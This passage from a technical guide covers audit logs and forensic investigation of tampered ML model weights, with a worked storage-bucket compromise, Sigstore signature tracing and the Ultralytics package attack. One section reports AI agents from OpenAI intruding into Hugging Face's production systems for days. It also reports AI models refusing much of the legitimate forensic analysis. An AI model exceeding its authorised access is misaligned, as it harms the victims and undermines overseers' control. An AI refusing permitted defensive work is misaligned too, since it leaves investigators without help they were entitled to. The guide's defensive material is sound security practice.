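A long-lived log is also a target, because its events may accidentally contain secrets. For example, an operating-system record that includes full commands will include any password typed in one. Download addresses can be just as sensitive. Storage services often issue temporary links that let anyone who has them fetch a file, so a log that copies the whole link gives its readers the same access. The logging program should remove such values before it sends the event, because nobody can remove them from write-once storage afterwards.

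The events also contain personal data, such as the names a.moreau and k.osei and the network addresses that employees used. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, so a company would find it hard to justify keeping everything forever in case of an attack. The AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law requires something different.

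The company can record a staff number instead of a name and keep the list of names in a separate system with stricter access. When it no longer needs to know who approved version 7, it can delete the name from the list without changing the event or breaking the hash chain. The event may still count as personal data if another field, such as a network address, identifies the employee, so the company should treat those fields the same way and set a deletion date for the events themselves.

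## How do investigators use the records after a compromise?

On 15 April, six weeks after the example company released version 7, somebody with access to its storage bucket replaces the larger of the two weights files. The registry entry stays the same. The cluster is in warn mode, because an administrator switched it over during a network outage two days earlier and nobody has switched it back. The company also has no alert yet for new bytes under an approved version, so the first warning comes from a signature check:

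```
event                  model_verification
time                   2026-04-15 06:31:50 UTC
model                  support-model, version 7
requester              pod serve-a9c4 on gpu-node-14
policy                 serving-models, revision 13
mode                   warn
model digest expected  7be1
model digest observed  a418
result                 failed (changed bytes)
action                 started

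differences
  weights-1.safetensors  expected 2ab6, 9.9 GB
                         observed 6f3d, 9.9 GB
```

The file is full size, so an interrupted download is unlikely. The person on duty saves a copy, then searches earlier records for whoever wrote the file and later records for everything it reached.

### Backwards to the write

| Question | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which write put the file there? | Storage writes with the new digest 6f3d | One upload at 02:14:09 UTC by backup-job, with access key k-52, from the address 198.51.100.7 |
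| What else did that key do? | All events with key k-52 since 1 April | Nightly backups from 10.4.2.60. From 198.51.100.7, a listing of the model folders at 23:47 on 14 April, a download of the old weights at 23:52, and the upload |
| Did anybody change the registry entry? | Registry changes for support-model after the release on 5 March | None |
| Who turned on warn mode? | Changes to the serving-models policy since 9 March | An administrator on 13 April, with an approved reason |

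AWS's *Identifying Amazon S3 requests using CloudTrail* includes queries that list who wrote or read stored files between two dates. The write query matches only "PutObject", so an investigator who copied it unchanged would miss this attack, because the 9.9 GB file was uploaded in parts.

For the second question, AWS's *How do I automatically create tables in Amazon Athena* has a query that lists all recorded activity for one access key. Here the unfamiliar address stands out because only the backup job uses k-52. If many jobs had shared the key, as they did at OpenAI's internal package registry, the intruder's activity would have been much harder to pick out. With temporary credentials, investigators also need to trace the session back to the original account, which they can do because AWS records who issued each session.

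The results show that the intruder had the key by 23:47 on 14 April, but not how they got it. To find that out, staff would have to examine the machines and programs that held the key. The search also reveals a mistake in the company's permissions, since a backup job needs to read the model's files but not overwrite them.

### Forwards to the servers

| Question | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which servers ran the altered weights? | Load events with the model digest a418 | 11 servers on 9 machines, the first at 06:32 UTC |
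| What did those machines contact? | Their network connections since loading, leaving out expected destinations | None |
| Which models derive from a418? | Conversion and training events with the parent a418 | A quantized copy, 3e90, made by job 5742 at 06:44 UTC |
| Where did that copy go? | Load events with the digest 3e90, and conversion and training events with the parent 3e90 | One test server, and no further copies |

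Of the cluster's 40 servers, 29 started before the upload and still hold the genuine weights in memory. All 40 load events name the model as "version 7", so staff can tell the two groups apart only by the digest. They also need the digest to tell the quantized models apart. A search for everything made from "version 7" would return both copies, including d5a8, which the company made from the genuine weights on 12 March. If further models had been made from 3e90, staff would have repeated the search with each new digest until it returned nothing.

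Altered safetensors weights would cause harm through the model's answers, so the lack of unusual connections is not reassuring. To find out which customers received those answers, the company needs the request logs of the 11 servers from 06:32 until it shut them down.

### The missing-log test

A company can test its records before an attack by rehearsing an investigation like this one with one log removed at a time.

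| Missing log | Question that staff can no longer answer | What partly fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Signature checks | Did the altered model fail a check before it started? | Load events show the digest a418, and the policy log shows warn mode |
| Storage writes | Who replaced the weights, and with which credential? | Signature checks narrow down the time |
| Storage reads | Did the intruder copy the weights? | The volume of outgoing traffic, if the company records it |
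| Registry changes | Who approved version 7, and has anyone changed its entry since? | The provenance attestation links 7be1 to job 5521 but does not name an approver |
| Load events | Which servers ran the altered weights? | Signature checks list the servers that fetched them, except any that skipped the check |
| Network records | Where did the affected machines send data? | Nothing in the other logs |
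| Conversion events | Which other models contain the altered weights? | A list of jobs that fetched version 7 after 02:14 |
| Download events | Which files did the company receive from the hub? | The attestation names the base model's revision |

In this case, losing the record of storage writes would hinder investigators most. If the last successful fetch of version 7 was at 18:20 on 14 April, staff would know that somebody replaced the file in the 12 hours before the first failed check, but everyone with write access would be a suspect. The file's date in S3 would show when it was uploaded, but not who uploaded it. S3's separate access log could help if the company had turned it on before the attack, but neither log covers requests made before it was turned on.

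Download events don't help this investigation because the attack happened after the download. They would be essential if the base model turned out to be malicious.

Losing the digest field from every log could be worse than losing one whole log. Without digests, the company would still have thousands of events about "version 7", but it could separate the 11 affected servers from the 29 others only by comparing start times. That would fail for any server that had loaded an older copy from a cache.

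### Recovery

The order of the repairs matters. If the company restored the weights before revoking k-52, the intruder could overwrite them again. A sensible sequence is:

1. Return the cluster to enforce mode, so that no more servers start with the altered weights.
2. Revoke k-52, end any sessions that the intruder opened with it, and remove the backup job's permission to write.
3. Take the original weights from the archive, compute the digest of the complete model and restore it only if the result is 7be1.
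4. Stop the 11 servers and the test server, delete their local copies and the quantized model 3e90, and start them again.
5. Search the load events to confirm that all 40 servers now run 7be1.

During the first three steps, the cluster cannot start new servers, but the 29 unaffected servers can keep answering customers. Staff should take the expected digest from the protected log because an intruder might have edited the current registry entry.

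The company should also replace every other long-lived secret that the intruder could have read. After a malicious Hugging Face repository appeared in May 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) advised affected companies to test that services reject the old credentials. For the example company, this means trying to use k-52 and checking that it is refused.

In this attack, the signature check exposed the altered file. If the altered model had carried a valid signature from release-job, the company would have to suspect everything release-job had signed. The company's verification events list the signed models that reached its servers. To find the others, it needs the transparency log because, as Trail of Bits points out, an intruder can hide other traces of a release, such as version tags and build logs.

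Sigstore's monitoring program can scan a chosen range of the log for one identity, which helps to establish when the misuse began, but the scan can be very slow. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that the older version of Sigstore's public log can't be searched by certificate identity, so a program looking for an automated job's signatures has to read every entry. NVIDIA found that the log grew about 50 times faster than a program could read it this way, so a continuous monitor would fall further behind every day. The newer version has no search function at all, but a program can read it about 100 times as fast because it fetches entries in blocks of 256. Most Sigstore programs still use the older version by default. The release job should therefore save the log position of each signature it makes, so that investigators know roughly where to start and stop.

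For each signature they find, staff look for a matching release job. A signature without one is unauthorized. Otherwise, they compare the signed digest with the one the job recorded.

How the company revokes a signer depends on the signing method. The keyless method has no permanent key to revoke, so the company has to suspend the job's right to obtain certificates and set the verifier to reject signatures from the period of misuse. Version 7 would stay valid, because a trusted timestamp shows that the job signed it on 3 March. If a permanent key were stolen and there were no trusted timestamps, the thief could backdate a forgery to March. The company would then have to reject the key altogether and re-sign its genuine models, which it would identify by digests recorded before the theft.

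### What Hugging Face's records showed

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026, the company's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. These figures come from the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

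Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine security alerts, and a correlation between several signals exposed the intrusion, but only late. The agents were inside the company's infrastructure for about two and a half days, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Several security tools produced signals during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, but the alerts were not given enough urgency and nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face sped up its alerting afterwards.

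To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face matched its platform's logs with some of the agents' own logs, which it had recovered while stopping the attack from an outside machine the agents used as a base. Researchers without access to either set of logs could learn much less. In an SC Media article, one group describes working from two publicly accessible repositories where the agents had stored files. The group could partly reconstruct about eight and a half hours of the roughly 108-hour campaign.

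Most of the 17,600 actions had failed. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as calling a reconstruction by hand "impractical". AI models did in hours what would usually have taken days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work. Their safety filters could not tell an attacker from an investigator submitting attack commands for analysis. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Running it on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

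Revoking only the credentials that turn up in a log search may leave other exposed credentials active. A plain scan of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, noze reports. The investigators found the rest after decoding the agents' data.

Hugging Face found no tampering with public models. The agents had gained permission to change some of its source code, so the company could not use access rights alone to rule out tampering. It compared its published container images and packages with their expected digests, and they matched.

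A list of credentials also connected the two companies' investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own inquiry. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

### Signed build records in the Ultralytics attack

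In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for image-recognition models. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how investigators used signed build records to distinguish between two methods of attack.

| Versions | Date | Signed build record | What investigators concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | 4 and 5 December | Present, from the project's usual workflow | Malicious code entered through the source code or the build |
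| 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | 7 December | Missing, with no matching activity in the source repository | The attacker uploaded the packages directly with a PyPI token |

Investigators used the records to rule out a stolen upload token for the first two versions, so they had only the source code and the build left to search. They then found that the attacker had targeted a cache used during the build.

Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, wrote that the attack had bypassed PyPI's signing. William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build the signing system, disagreed. Socket reports that he pointed to the valid attestations on the malicious packages. The attestations were accurate because the usual workflow had built the packages.

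The token used in the second round was probably left over from before the project adopted short-lived credentials. If the maintainers had revoked it after the first round, the attacker could not have used it on 7 December. PyPI advises projects in this position to replace all long-lived secrets, even if there is no evidence that they were stolen.

### Searching old logs for new digests

Security researchers often publish a malicious file's digest long after companies have downloaded it. Suppose a researcher announces on 30 June that the base model's larger weights file, with the digest 3f0a, contains a backdoor. The example company runs two searches:

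```
query    download events with the file digest 3f0a
result   job 5521, 2 March, examplelab/base-7b at revision a41c

query    models made by job 5521, and every model made from those
result   7be1 (version 7)
         a418 (altered copy of version 7)
         d5a8 and 3e90 (quantized copies)
```

The failed signature check links a418 to job 5521. The conversion events alone would not have shown this link, because the intruder did not record a parent. The searches also make 7be1 suspect, although the company restored it in April as the known good version. Staff have to test whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning, or return to a version built on a different base model.

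A published digest usually identifies a single file, so the company has to search the digests of individual files as well as those of whole models. The logged and published digests must also come from the same hash algorithm. If a log contains only SHA-1 values and the researcher published a SHA-256 digest, staff need an archived copy of the file to compute its SHA-256 digest.

Names and times are useful when a log has no digests, but they are less exact. The Malspark scan led to malicious model files that had the same bytes under several names. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) gives the hours when each Ultralytics version was available. Version 8.3.41, for example, was on PyPI from 20:51 UTC on 4 December until 09:15 the next morning. A search of that period would find direct downloads, but a company's mirror could have supplied the same package days later.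 Stored lists of each program's components avoid this problem. According to bernat.tech's *Defense in Depth* (2026), they let a company find out in minutes instead of days whether an attack affects it.

A search of the download logs that finds nothing is stronger evidence when the logs cover more downloads. Suppose staff believe there is a 10% chance that somebody at the company downloaded a malicious file, and the logs cover 60% of downloads. Out of 100 companies in this position, 10 downloaded the file and 6 of those will find it. The other 94 will find nothing, although 4 of them have the file. A search that finds nothing therefore lowers the chance from 10% to about 4%. If the logs covered 95% of downloads, it would fall to about 0.6%.

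Even these figures hold only if the gaps are random, which they often are not. For example, a log written only by the training script would miss every copy of the fake Privacy Filter that staff made with Git.

Before relying on an empty result, staff should run the same query for an event they know happened, such as the upload of version 7 on 3 March. If that event doesn't appear either, the problem is in the query or the log. For example, staff may have searched AWS's event history, which leaves out data-plane events. A query also returns nothing if the search table is divided by date and staff haven't added the dates in question.

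When a search finds nothing, the report should state what the search covered. Dubach makes this point about Hugging Face, which found no bulk copying of its database in the records it examined. That finding does not rule out that data left the company. The example company could report that it found no match for a digest in the download events of 38 of its 40 machines between 1 March and 30 June, and name the two machines whose logs are missing.
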